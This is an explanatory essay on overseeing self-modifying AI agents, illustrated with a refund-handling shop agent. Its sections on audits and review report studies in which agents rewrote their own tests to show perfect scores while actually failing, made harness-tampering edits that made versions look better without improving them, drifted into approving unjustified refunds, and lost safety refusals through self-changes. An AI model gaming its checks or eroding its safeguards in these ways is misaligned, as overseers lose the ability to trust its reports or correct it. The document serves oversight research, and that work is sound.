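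A test result applies to the version of the agent that was tested. A self-change can alter the agent's behavior, its description of that behavior, or both, so an explanation that was faithful before the change may be false afterward, even if its wording stays the same.

Newer versions aren't reliably better in this respect. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 1.84% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.45% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate. But successors can improve. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) describes a system that forecasts the effects of its edits from the outcomes of past ones, and its forecasts became more accurate with experience. In *VERSE*, models that could revise their own editing procedure learned to check whether a draft would break something. They ran this check in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared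 with 2 of 89 for models with a fixed procedure. The shop can't assume that a new version is better or worse without measuring it.

The advice from Pu and colleagues to recheck earlier explanations after a change to the improvement procedure applies to these tests too. Running every test after every edit would be expensive, so the shop can choose according to what changed:

| What changed | What to test again |
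|---|---|
| One rule | Predictions for that rule and for others that apply to the same customers |
| Memory | Predictions across all the agent's work, plus removal of the new notes |
| Weights or the underlying model | Every test, including questions about invented changes |
| The Sunday review | Removal of the claimed trigger, using several past weeks |

About half the test conversations should stay the same from one version to the next, so that the results are comparable. The rest should be new, in case the agent has stored or trained on the old ones. The shop should also run the previous version on the new conversations. Otherwise it can't tell whether the explanations have become less faithful or the conversations have become harder to predict.

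## Questioning a proposed change and deciding whether it stays

Once the reviewer trusts the explanation of the edit to rule 7, she knows roughly what the edit would do. She still has to decide whether the shop should adopt it, since a faithful explanation can describe a harmful change.

### The steps of a review

A review can follow six steps, each of which adds an entry to the change record:

1. **Proposal.** The agent submits the exact edit, its explanation and its predictions. It can't alter them afterwards, and a reworded edit counts as a new proposal.
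2. **Questions.** Employees have a fixed period, perhaps two working days, to ask about the edit.
3. **Evidence.** Someone looks up the answers in the records or runs a test.
4. **Decision.** A named employee accepts the edit, rejects it, or accepts it for a limited trial with an end date.
5. **Reasons.** She writes down which evidence settled the matter, which objections she overruled and what would change her mind.
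6. **Appeal.** Anyone who asked a question can take the decision to a second person who had no part in the first one.

The right to question a proposed change should extend well beyond the reviewer. An engineer may know that the claims lookup sometimes fails, and someone in finance will notice refund costs first. Customers don't see draft rules, but the staff who answer their complaints can ask what happens to people without a camera.

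The reviewer may accept some answers from the agent, but most have to come from elsewhere:

| Question | Where the answer must come from | If there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly would change? | Stored states before and after the edit | Reject the edit |
| Did the failure behind it really happen? | The original conversations | Send the proposal back |
| Does the edit repair that failure? | A fresh test | Keep the old rule |
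| What does it damage? | A fresh test on protected cases that the shop chooses | Keep the old rule |
| Who would the agent treat differently? | Fresh tests on pairs of customers who differ in one detail | Keep the old rule, or run a small trial |
| Can the shop undo it? | A rehearsed rollback | Accept only if the possible harm is small |
| Why did the agent propose it? | The agent's statement, as a lead to test | Record the reason as unknown and decide on the other evidence |

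The agent can help answer the first six questions, for instance by pointing to the conversations it used, but someone still has to open those conversations. Only the last question can go unanswered without delaying the edit, because a rule can work well even if nobody knows how the agent arrived at it.

Keeping the old rule is the right default because otherwise proposals that are hard to check would be more likely to be adopted. The exception is when the old rule is causing harm. For example, if the agent is paying some claims twice, the shop should pass those claims to staff while it tests the fix.

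Rejections should be open to appeal as well as acceptances, since a useful edit can fail because of a badly chosen test. During an appeal against an acceptance, the old rule should stay in force if the new one could cause the shop to pay out money it can't recover.

### Proof and measurement

The reviewer also needs to know how strong the evidence must be. The strictest standard comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the change is useful. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the proof must compare making the change with carrying on as before, including the search for further proofs. A rewrite that would improve the program today could therefore be rejected if waiting would lead to a better one.

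For rule 7, such a proof would need a mathematical description of the shop's customers, including how many will lie once they learn that a first claim needs no photo. The description could contain probabilities, since the design allows for uncertainty, but if it assumes that 2% of customers will lie and 10% do, the proof can be valid and the new rule still bad for the shop. Wu and colleagues think the main difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learning system.

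Tests support a weaker claim, that the new version scores higher than the old one on a stated kind of task, with a known chance of error. The claim covers only what someone tested. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the training procedure that produced it, because one good model doesn't show that the procedure will produce another. Similarly, a good new rule 7 is weak evidence that the Sunday review proposes good rules.

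### The Self-Healing Harness

The admission gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* relies on measured tests. A program outside the agent scores the agent's work after each turn and checks for stalls or sudden drops. If it finds one, it leaves a notice, and the agent can read the evidence and write a new rule for itself.

To test a rule, the gate replays up to three failure cases, which are past sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two protected cases. It scores each session from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether the agent completed the task and whether it used its tools correctly. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the new score minus the old one for case $i$ on measure $j$. The gate accepts the rule if

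$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(i) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failure case}$$

$$\Delta_j(i) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every replayed case and every measure}$$

The second condition takes priority, so a single drop of 0.05 is enough to reject a rule, no matter how much the rule helps elsewhere. Smaller drops pass, and they can add up over many accepted rules.

When a task can't be replayed or the replay is inconclusive, the gate uses a forward trial. It accepts the rule if, over the next three sessions, the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This test is much weaker than a replay, because the sessions differ from the earlier ones and the gate checks no protected cases. When there is no history, the gate sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so one session without the failure is enough for the rule to pass. If the failure really occurs in half of all sessions,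 a useless rule has a $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ chance of being accepted. On one benchmark, where every decision depended on forward trials, the gate rejected nothing.

The researchers ran the system with four models on three families of benchmark tasks. In 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay led to 420 acceptances and 383 rejections. In 211 of those rejections (55%), the rule helped with the failure it was written for but damaged something that had worked before. So a third of the 631 rules that helped with their target did measurable damage elsewhere, and a reviewer who looked only at the target would have accepted all 631.

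The true share could be higher or lower. Two protected cases are too few to reveal most side effects, but agents also vary from one run to the next, and the researchers didn't measure whether the verdict would be the same after a second replay. Suppose an unchanged agent's score on a case varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and will be −0.05 or worse about 24% of the time. With five cases and one measure, a harmless rule would fail the second condition about 75% of the time. Replaying each case several times and comparing averages would make such failures less common.

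Agents with the Self-Healing Harness completed more tasks than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The study didn't include agents that kept their new rules without testing them first, so it can't show how much of the gain came from testing them.

The design also assumes the agent is non-adversarial. The agent can't edit the gate, the scoring or the stored cases, but the system has no defence against an agent that finds another place to store a behaviour, manipulates the scoring or writes a rule whose harm the scores don't capture. A rule is also in force while the gate evaluates it. That is harmless in a benchmark, but a forward trial at the shop would apply the rule to real customers.

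### Applying the rule to a refund change

Suppose the shop copies this gate and tests the edit that removes the photo requirement for first claims. It replays three conversations in which the customer gave up after the agent asked for a photo, and two that went well. The scores are invented, and measures that barely moved are left out:

| Case | Measure | Old rule | New rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
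| Failure: customer couldn't upload a photo of a broken mug | Claim resolved | 0.40 | 0.85 | +0.45 |
| Failure: customer had thrown the item away | Claim resolved | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.03 |
| Failure: customer was angry about a late delivery | Claim resolved | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Protected: parcel never arrived | Correct payment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Protected: photo showed an undamaged lamp | Correct payment | 0.95 | 0.35 | −0.60 |

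The edit meets the first condition because of the broken mug. It fails the second because the agent now pays for the undamaged lamp, so the gate rejects it.

This result depends on which protected cases the gate picked. If the shop has 40 of them, and in four of those a photo exposed a false claim, a random choice of two misses all four 81% of the time. Replaying ten would reduce that to 30%. The Self-Healing Harness doesn't rank protected cases by how closely they relate to the edit, and its developers list such ranking as an untested improvement. An employee can choose the cases by hand, and for an edit about photos should choose ones in which the photo made a difference.

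The agent might then propose a narrower rule: "If a customer says they can't send a photo, pass the claim to a member of staff." If the mug case rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the lamp case falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the rule passes. The improvement may be real, but the agent has had a second attempt at the same five cases, and with enough attempts a useless rule will pass.

### How errors accumulate

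Suppose a test wrongly accepts a useless change 5% of the time. If the agent submits 100 useless changes and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%.$$

On average, five will. An agent that proposes ten edits every Sunday reaches 100 in ten weeks.

Many self-modifying systems use an even looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own prompts. When no large improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and a check on fresh questions found that 72% to 100% of those edits hadn't helped. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

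PACE replaces that rule with a bet. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its current total on the new version at each of these questions. The total grows by half if the new version is right and halves if the old one is. The test accepts the change as soon as the total reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, because $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$, but with one loss it takes ten wins.

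A useless change wins and loses equally often, so the expected total never rises above 1. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter when the test stops. This lets the shop stop early when the evidence is clear, while stopping an ordinary 5% test early isn't safe.

In the same experiments, PACE accepted less than one change per run when no large improvement was available. When ZayxShawn planted one real improvement among useless edits, PACE found it every time and accepted nothing else. With a smaller planted improvement of 18 percentage points, it kept 14 of those points. The tests were small, with three to five runs each. The 5% limit applies to each proposal separately, so if 100 useless proposals each had the full 5% chance of being accepted, there would still be the 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

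### Limiting errors over a whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of even one false acceptance over a whole run. Their method, SGM, treats the 5% as a budget and gives test number $k$ the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares, and restarting the program must not reset the count. So a resubmitted edit or a retest after an appeal should count as a new attempt at the shop.

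Using stricter levels for later tests makes real improvements harder to accept. In one simulated setting, a test at the 5% level accepted a modest real improvement 28.7% of the time, but a test at the level used for the tenth test accepted it only 4.6% of the time. In simulations with a mix of good, useless and harmful changes, 0.15% to 0.20% of SGM's runs contained a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used the 5% level. But SGM also ended with lower performance and needed more evaluation in all four settings, and nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that would have made no difference. A team that can easily undo such changes may not want that much protection.

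SGM needs fresh evidence for each test, meaning a new sample that had no influence on the proposal. Few organisations have an endless supply of fresh test cases. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, offer a method called REUSE for working with one fixed set. The danger they address is that an agent that sees its scores will gradually fit its proposals to the test cases. Under REUSE, the agent learns only whether a change passed, so the only thing it can adapt to is the sequence of past decisions. The method divides the error budget among all the sequences that could have occurred. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each candidate gets

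$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{0.05}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

With one candidate per round, the first candidate's share is 1.25%. In round 10, after two acceptances, the share is about one in a million. Counting only test cases that exactly one version gets right, the new version would need to win about 7 in a row in the first round and 20 in the tenth. REUSE also reserves part of each share for estimating the size of the gain, which slightly increases the number of wins needed in both rounds.

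Sun and colleagues compared several acceptance rules on a task in which a language model repeatedly adjusted a program that classifies land by forest type. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. These are the results for 30 runs with 2,000 test examples:

| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
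| Keep the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE reached almost the same accuracy as the loosest rule with a quarter of the changes. It probably did better than the equal division because it uses more of its budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. With 10,000 examples, the equal division nearly matched it, at 6.90 points compared with 7.19. The comparison covers a single task with plenty of data, and the researchers haven't yet tried the method on agents that write code or talk to customers.

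A small shop would have trouble meeting such a standard. Suppose it has 200 test conversations, and the old and new versions get different results on a fifth of them. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an edit in the first round would have to improve the success rate by about 10 percentage points before REUSE could reliably detect the improvement. By the tenth round, after two accepted edits, it would have to improve the rate by about 17 points. Most edits to a rules file produce smaller improvements than that. The shop can collect more cases, submit fewer and better proposals, or accept a higher risk of error for edits that are easy to undo.

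REUSE also conflicts with recording reasons. If the reviewer writes "rejected because the agent paid for the undamaged lamp" and the agent reads it, the lamp case is no longer a fair test of the next proposal. The shop can resolve this with two sets of cases. The agent sees detailed results on a practice set but learns only the decision from a sealed set. Only employees and auditors can read the full reasons for that decision.

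### How much people can review

None of these acceptance tests involved human reviewers, so they can't show how many bad changes a person would catch, but they do give an idea of the workload. The Self-Healing Harness study produced 2,306 proposals from about 5,500 attempts at tasks. At 15 minutes per proposal, one person would need more than 14 working weeks to read them all, or nearly eight to read only the 1,244 that passed.

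Some faults are also hard to find by reading, such as the missing "of the form" in He's experiment, so reviewers need the test results next to the text. The shop can measure how well its reviewers do by planting edits with known faults. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten planted faults when she reads five edits a day but only five out of ten when she reads forty, then forty a day is too many.

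A strict automatic gate can greatly reduce the number of changes a person has to review. In the land classification test, a person checking every accepted change would have read 13 per run under the loosest rule and about 3 under REUSE, with almost no loss of accuracy. People usually argue for such gates because they prevent errors, but the time they save may matter just as much to an organisation with one reviewer.

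The remaining effort should go where a mistake would cost most. Length is a bad guide, because one line can remove the €50 limit. For the refund agent, the levels could be:

| Change | Review |
|---|---|
| Wording or tone, with no effect on payments or permissions | Automatic tests, and an employee reads a random tenth afterwards |
| A rule about who gets a refund or what they must provide | One reviewer decides before the change takes effect |
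| New tools, large additions to memory, weight updates | A reviewer and an engineer, followed by a limited trial |
| The Sunday review, the gate, the protected cases or these levels | The head of the department, with a separate test of the new procedure |

The agent shouldn't choose the level for its own edits. A program can assign most levels based on the component that changed and the permissions involved, and any edit it can't place should go up a level. The random sample is the only way to discover that apparently harmless edits are affecting payments.

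The last row needs the most care. Wu and colleagues say that approving a change under one evaluation rule doesn't authorise changing the rule itself. Pu and colleagues add that a change to what a system must or must not do must be authorised and checked for its effects on the people concerned.

### The objection from speed

A more basic objection to human review is that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Hyperagents, raise this concern and doubt that safety can rest only on absolute guarantees or full interpretability. They describe the task as balancing the benefits of such systems against how far people are willing to trust them without checking every step, and say that this depends partly on transparency and control.

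In their experiments, the researchers ran the agents' code in isolated containers with limited computing resources and no general access to outside networks, and kept the final test tasks hidden from the agents. An agent could still have learned to exploit the scoring of its training tasks. The researchers also expect such safeguards to become strained or even infeasible as systems grow more capable.

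One reply is that even if an agent writes proposals faster than people can read them, the proposals don't have to take effect unread. If the agent doesn't control the approval step, unread changes wait, and the company can set a weekly limit that its reviewers can handle. But an edit tested against version 31 needs another test if version 34 is running by the time someone reads it, and a company whose competitors move faster will be tempted to approve the waiting changes unread.

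Another option is to automate the checking. In the Self-Healing Harness study, this raised spending to 1.72 times the original level and made runs take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long, so automatic review also slows a system down. People still have to check the automatic reviewer. During development, the model that scored the agents' work wrongly marked them down for using the harness's own read-only tools, an error that appeared in 14% of sampled explanations. Someone had to read the explanations to notice the error, and new instructions then reduced it to 0.17%. A gate that tests changes one at a time can also miss harm caused by several accepted changes together.

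The third reply is to restrict what the system may change, as Zhang and colleagues did by keeping the evaluation and the choice of parents fixed. People can then still compare the scores of versions they have no time to read. The researchers say this made the work safer and more stable but also limits how far the system can improve, and they suggest letting future versions modify both.

The objection is a convincing case against relying on people to read every change. It is weaker against a rule that a change becomes permanent only after it passes a test and, where the stakes are high, a person approves it. That rule can work however quickly the system proposes changes, as long as the system's owner accepts that many useful changes will wait or never be adopted. The rule stops working if the system can edit it, because people then no longer control how many changes they have to understand.

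## Auditing the changes that have accumulated

After a year, the refund agent might carry forty accepted edits to its rules, several hundred notes and twelve weight updates. Someone approved each change by comparing it with the version running at the time, but nobody approved the combination. In an audit of accumulated changes, reviewers examine the current agent and try to trace any problem to the changes that caused it.

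### How acceptable changes add up to an unacceptable system

Changes can come to depend on each other. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) examines agents whose model and written skills developed together. Rewording the skills without changing their meaning removed 52% to 93% of the benefit they provided, and the mildest rewording often did the most damage. After the rewording, 13% to 23% of tasks switched between success and failure, compared with 6% to 8% from ordinary variation between runs. If the shop trains its agent every month on conversations handled under the current rules, an edit that only tidies the wording of rule 7 could change how the agent treats claims, and a reviewer comparing the two wordings would have no reason to object.

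Later versions also inherit early faults. In Hyperagents, for example, they inherited the instruction to skip security certificates. By the time someone notices such a fault, dozens of later changes may rely on it.

The tests used to measure an AI's changes can change too. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised both its program and the tests that judged the program. GPT-5.5 ended with perfect scores on its own tests in all five games. But its Pong program actually lost every point, and its Seaquest program scored 0, compared with 68 for random play.

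Allowing the models only to make their tests stricter didn't solve the problem. In the game Breakout, four of six models finished with lower real scores under this rule than without it. A fixed outside test worked better. It compared each new program with the current one, and the model learned only whether the program had passed. All six models then finished with higher real scores than without protection, though with three runs per model the results varied widely.

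### Harm from changes that were useful when the agent made them

Shao and colleagues use the name misevolution for self-changes that lead to unintended harm. Besides the tests of memory and tools, they followed two small models training on coding tasks that the models had set for themselves. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how safely the models responded to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

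A service agent with memory dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every tenth round. It remained safe until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. An audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, so the shop should run a small set of fixed tests after every change rather than rely on a yearly audit alone.

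A harmless-looking change to an agent's workflow also made it less safe. An automatic search for a better way to write code produced a workflow that generates three solutions and then combines them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to pick the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

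The tool tests show how a change that was safe when made can become unsafe later. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The 76% in the paper's introduction was the highest rate for any single model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the tool itself was vulnerable in 28% of cases. In another 40%, the tool was secure and a reviewer who examined only the tool would have approved it, but the agent later used it without the necessary checks.

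*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) compares agents that change themselves with copies that don't. The agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, it first did five ordinary tasks that encouraged it to be faster, more thorough or more consistent, and it could change its rules, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped further changes and gave it five new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. A copy that had never changed itself did the same tasks.

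Across three models, the changed assistants completed 47.2% of 720 later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged ones. But the changed assistants had safety failures in 316 of those tasks, while the unchanged ones had none. One assistant, for instance, wrote a tool that left private details in a document unless someone asked it to remove them.

These figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers rewrote tasks up to five times to find versions in which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one stayed safe. Across all versions, the changed assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). This comparison is better evidence that self-changes raise the risk, but the researchers still designed the tasks to provoke failures, so neither percentage measures how common such failures are in ordinary use.

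Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for rules and 37.1% for memory. Faults in tools were also harder to notice, since the assistant's reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool. For one model, a monitor that read this reasoning stopped about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to rules or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools.

### An audit of five released systems

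For *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao searched the published runs of five systems for faulty edits. They count an edit as faulty if it makes a version look better without improving it, or if it breaks a condition the process depends on, such as keeping accurate records or staying within permissions. They compare the code before and after each edit, so finding a faulty one doesn't imply that the agent meant to cheat.

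Real edits don't come with reliable labels, so the researchers first built a test set. The language model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote pairs of edits and inserted them into recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one was faulty. People checked part of the set.

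On 1,765 examples, Claude Opus 5 was the best at separating faulty edits from sound ones, with an accuracy of 90.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Identifying the kind of fault was much harder. Opus correctly named which part of the process was affected in 47.6% of cases and which condition was broken in 49.5%, and no other model did better than 53% on either. When such an auditor flags an edit, there is good reason to look at it, but the auditor's diagnosis is often wrong.

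For the real runs, Wang and colleagues used a single, much cheaper model, GPT 5.6 Luna. In a harder test, which required finding the faulty lines within a whole change, Luna had caught 74.9% of the planted faults and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted sound edits. The table shows what Luna reported on the real runs. An iteration is one round of changes.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings still present in the final best agent |
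|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not available |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS searches for new agent designs. ScientistOne does automated research and edits its workspace, but it doesn't develop its own harness. The last column gives averages over several runs. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne retained fewer, but their runs lasted at most 20 iterations, which left less time for faults to build up.

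All of these figures depend on Luna's judgement. The researchers inspected only a sample of its 774 findings by hand. Many could be false alarms, because one iteration can contain many edits. If Luna's errors are independent, ten sound edits would produce at least one false alarm 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted ones, which the researchers designed to resemble faults. Still, the table can't show what share of iterations contained a real fault.

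The findings also don't show that the systems' published results are wrong. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code, but its developers kept the official evaluation fixed in their main experiments. These findings therefore probably concern checks inside the part of the program that the system could edit.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Suppose the shop runs an auditor with Luna's error rates on 1,000 edits, 20 of which are faulty. It catches 20 × 0.749 ≈ 15 of them and misses 5. It also flags 980 × 0.063 ≈ 62 of the sound edits. Of the 77 alarms, only 15 are real, or about one in five. The share depends heavily on how common faults are:

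| Faulty edits in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 62 | 19% |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 57 | 57% |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 75% |

So the auditor's flag alone isn't enough reason for the shop to undo an edit or report it as a fault. The auditor is still useful for deciding which edits people should read. At 15 minutes per edit, an employee could check the 77 flagged edits in about 19 hours, while reading all 1,000 would take 250 hours.

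The five missed faults are among the 923 edits that raised no alarm. If the employee also reads 100 of these, chosen at random, she has about a 44% chance of including at least one of the five. She would do better to choose edits that affect payments or permissions, where a missed fault would do more harm.

A more sensitive auditor doesn't remove the problem. GPT 5.6 Sol caught 86.7% of planted faults and flagged 9.3% of sound edits, at about 31 times Luna's cost. On the same 1,000 edits, it would catch 17 faulty ones and raise 91 false alarms. Using both models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Pu and colleagues warn that correlated errors limit the value of extra model judges. All these rates come from planted faults, so the shop should remeasure them on its own edits.

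### Fixed tests and a frozen version

Reading edits one by one isn't enough, so the main part of an audit should test how the whole agent behaves.

The shop needs a set of test conversations that the agent can't see or change, and a scoring method that stays fixed for the whole lineage. The set should be separate from the admission gate's protected cases, because every accepted edit had to do well enough on those cases, so good results on them are weak evidence about anything else. Pu and colleagues recommend testing disposable copies of the agent and keeping the results out of anything the agent learns from. If the shop has to change the scoring method, it should score the same saved versions with both the old and new methods.

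The shop should then compare the current agent with a frozen earlier version, preferably the last one that passed a full audit, and with a few versions in between. It should rerun the frozen version on the same conversations as the current agent instead of using its old score.

Each version should attempt every conversation several times because results vary between runs. In *EvoSkill v2* (2026), an agent tried each task three times. Depending on the stage of the experiment, 7% to 21% of spreadsheet tasks and 16% to 53% of banking tasks had mixed results.

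The results should cover each mandatory requirement separately, because a better average can hide a serious failure. Pu and colleagues would count a lineage as failing if any assessed version broke a mandatory requirement, even if the first and last versions passed. For example, if the agent revealed customers' addresses to strangers for two weeks in March, the lineage fails even though the current version is safe.

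### Removing inherited changes one at a time

If the current agent pays more false claims than the frozen version, the shop still has to find out which change is responsible. Das and colleagues could attribute failures only to self-change as a whole, because their unchanged assistant had none of the changes. They point out that attributing a failure to one change requires a copy of the agent that differs only in that change.

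The shop can make such copies by taking the current agent and leaving out one inherited change at a time. Suppose it runs each copy on 100 false claims, with these invented results:

| Version | False claims paid |
|---|---|
| Frozen version from January | 5 |
| Current agent | 24 |
| Current agent without the edit to rule 7 | 22 |
| Current agent without the notes about happy customers | 23 |
| Current agent without either | 6 |

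Removing only the edit or only the notes makes almost no difference, because either one is enough to make the agent pay. An auditor who stopped after the single removals would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible. Testing every pair isn't practical, since forty edits make 780 pairs. When single removals don't explain the difference, the auditor can remove changes in groups, such as everything that affects damage claims, and then narrow the group down.

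Removing a change can also make it look more valuable than it was. If later changes rely on an old rule, the agent may fail without that rule, even if a different rule would have worked better from the start.

When a fault appeared suddenly, the auditor can find the change responsible faster by using the archive of earlier versions. The auditor tests the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch from good to bad behaviour, and repeats this until only one change is left. With forty versions, this takes at most six tests. The method would have suited the service agent whose safety collapsed after one refund, but it wouldn't have helped with the models that became slightly less safe as training went on, because no single step was responsible.

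### A fresh audit when the improvement procedure changes

The audit also gives the shop some idea of how good future edits will be, as long as the same procedure produces and accepts them. Once the agent edits its Sunday review, or the shop replaces the gate, the old results are no longer a basis for predicting the quality of new edits. The shop should audit the last version made under the old procedure and use it as the frozen version from then on.

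To learn whether the new procedure is better, the shop can start the old and new procedures from that version, run them under matched conditions without letting either alter itself, and apply the fixed tests to both lineages. Such comparisons are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies claiming to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four had compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with matched budgets.

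After the new procedure has been in use, Pu and colleagues would also repeat the tests of stopping the system and rolling it back. These tests should cover the agent's memory, tools, permissions and pending actions, because a stop command that worked last month may not reach a process the agent has added since.

### Checking that a repair worked

The shop also needs the fixed tests after it repairs a fault, because repairs can be incomplete. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its stored memories as references and not as rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step in the altered workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Each instruction reversed only about a quarter of the earlier drop in refusals. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe responses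 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

If the shop can remove the harmful change, it should try that before adding an instruction to counteract it. It should then run the fixed tests on the repaired agent and its next few successors, because the agent may learn the same behaviour again from similar conversations.

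## Telling users that the system has changed

After the shop has approved a change and audited the agent, the people who work with it still expect it to behave as it did before. An employee who has watched it for months knows roughly when it gets things right. She might leave claims for broken goods to the agent and check claims for incomplete orders herself. This is sensible until the agent changes itself and its mistakes shift to the claims for broken goods, which she doesn't check.

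### How a better version can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced a measure for this problem. The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old version handles 80 of 100 claims correctly and the new one handles 90, but the new one gets wrong 10 that the old one got right. Compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. It could have been 100% with the same two accuracies, so the employee can't tell from the rise from 80 to 90 whether her habits are still safe.

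If she checks and corrects exactly the 20 claims that the old version got wrong, the update has this effect:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistakes | 20 | 10 |
| Mistakes among the 20 claims she checks | 20 | 0 |
| Mistakes among the 80 claims she doesn't check | 0 | 10 |

The agent makes half as many mistakes, but the number that reach customers rises from 0 to 10.

Bansal and colleagues found the same effect with real people. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the work, describes an experiment in which participants made decisions with advice from an AI over 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced the AI, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate. Teams did better if the update was compatible with what participants had learned, but worse if the new AI made errors in new places, even though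 it was more accurate. Performance later settled again.

The researchers also simulated updates for three high-stakes classification tasks. Training on more data made the classifiers more accurate but could leave compatibility surprisingly low. Their remedy adds a penalty for new mistakes during training:

$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

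A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping the old successes, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Other researchers have tried to improve this trade-off. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user, and *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter that keeps an updated language model closer to its predecessor's correct answers. But the trade-off remains. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves what an image classifier has already learned, but can make it worse at learning new categories.

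### What real updates lose

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the losses in released language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Formerly correct answers lost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
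| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | 27.4% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 2.6% | 97.4% |

Even the update with the largest gain in the table got almost a quarter of the questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. The MMLU-Pro losses would probably matter less to a user than their size suggests. The old models answered without written reasoning and got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, and the correct answers lost in the updates tended to be ones the old models had been unsure of. Some were presumably lucky guesses that users would not have learned to rely on.

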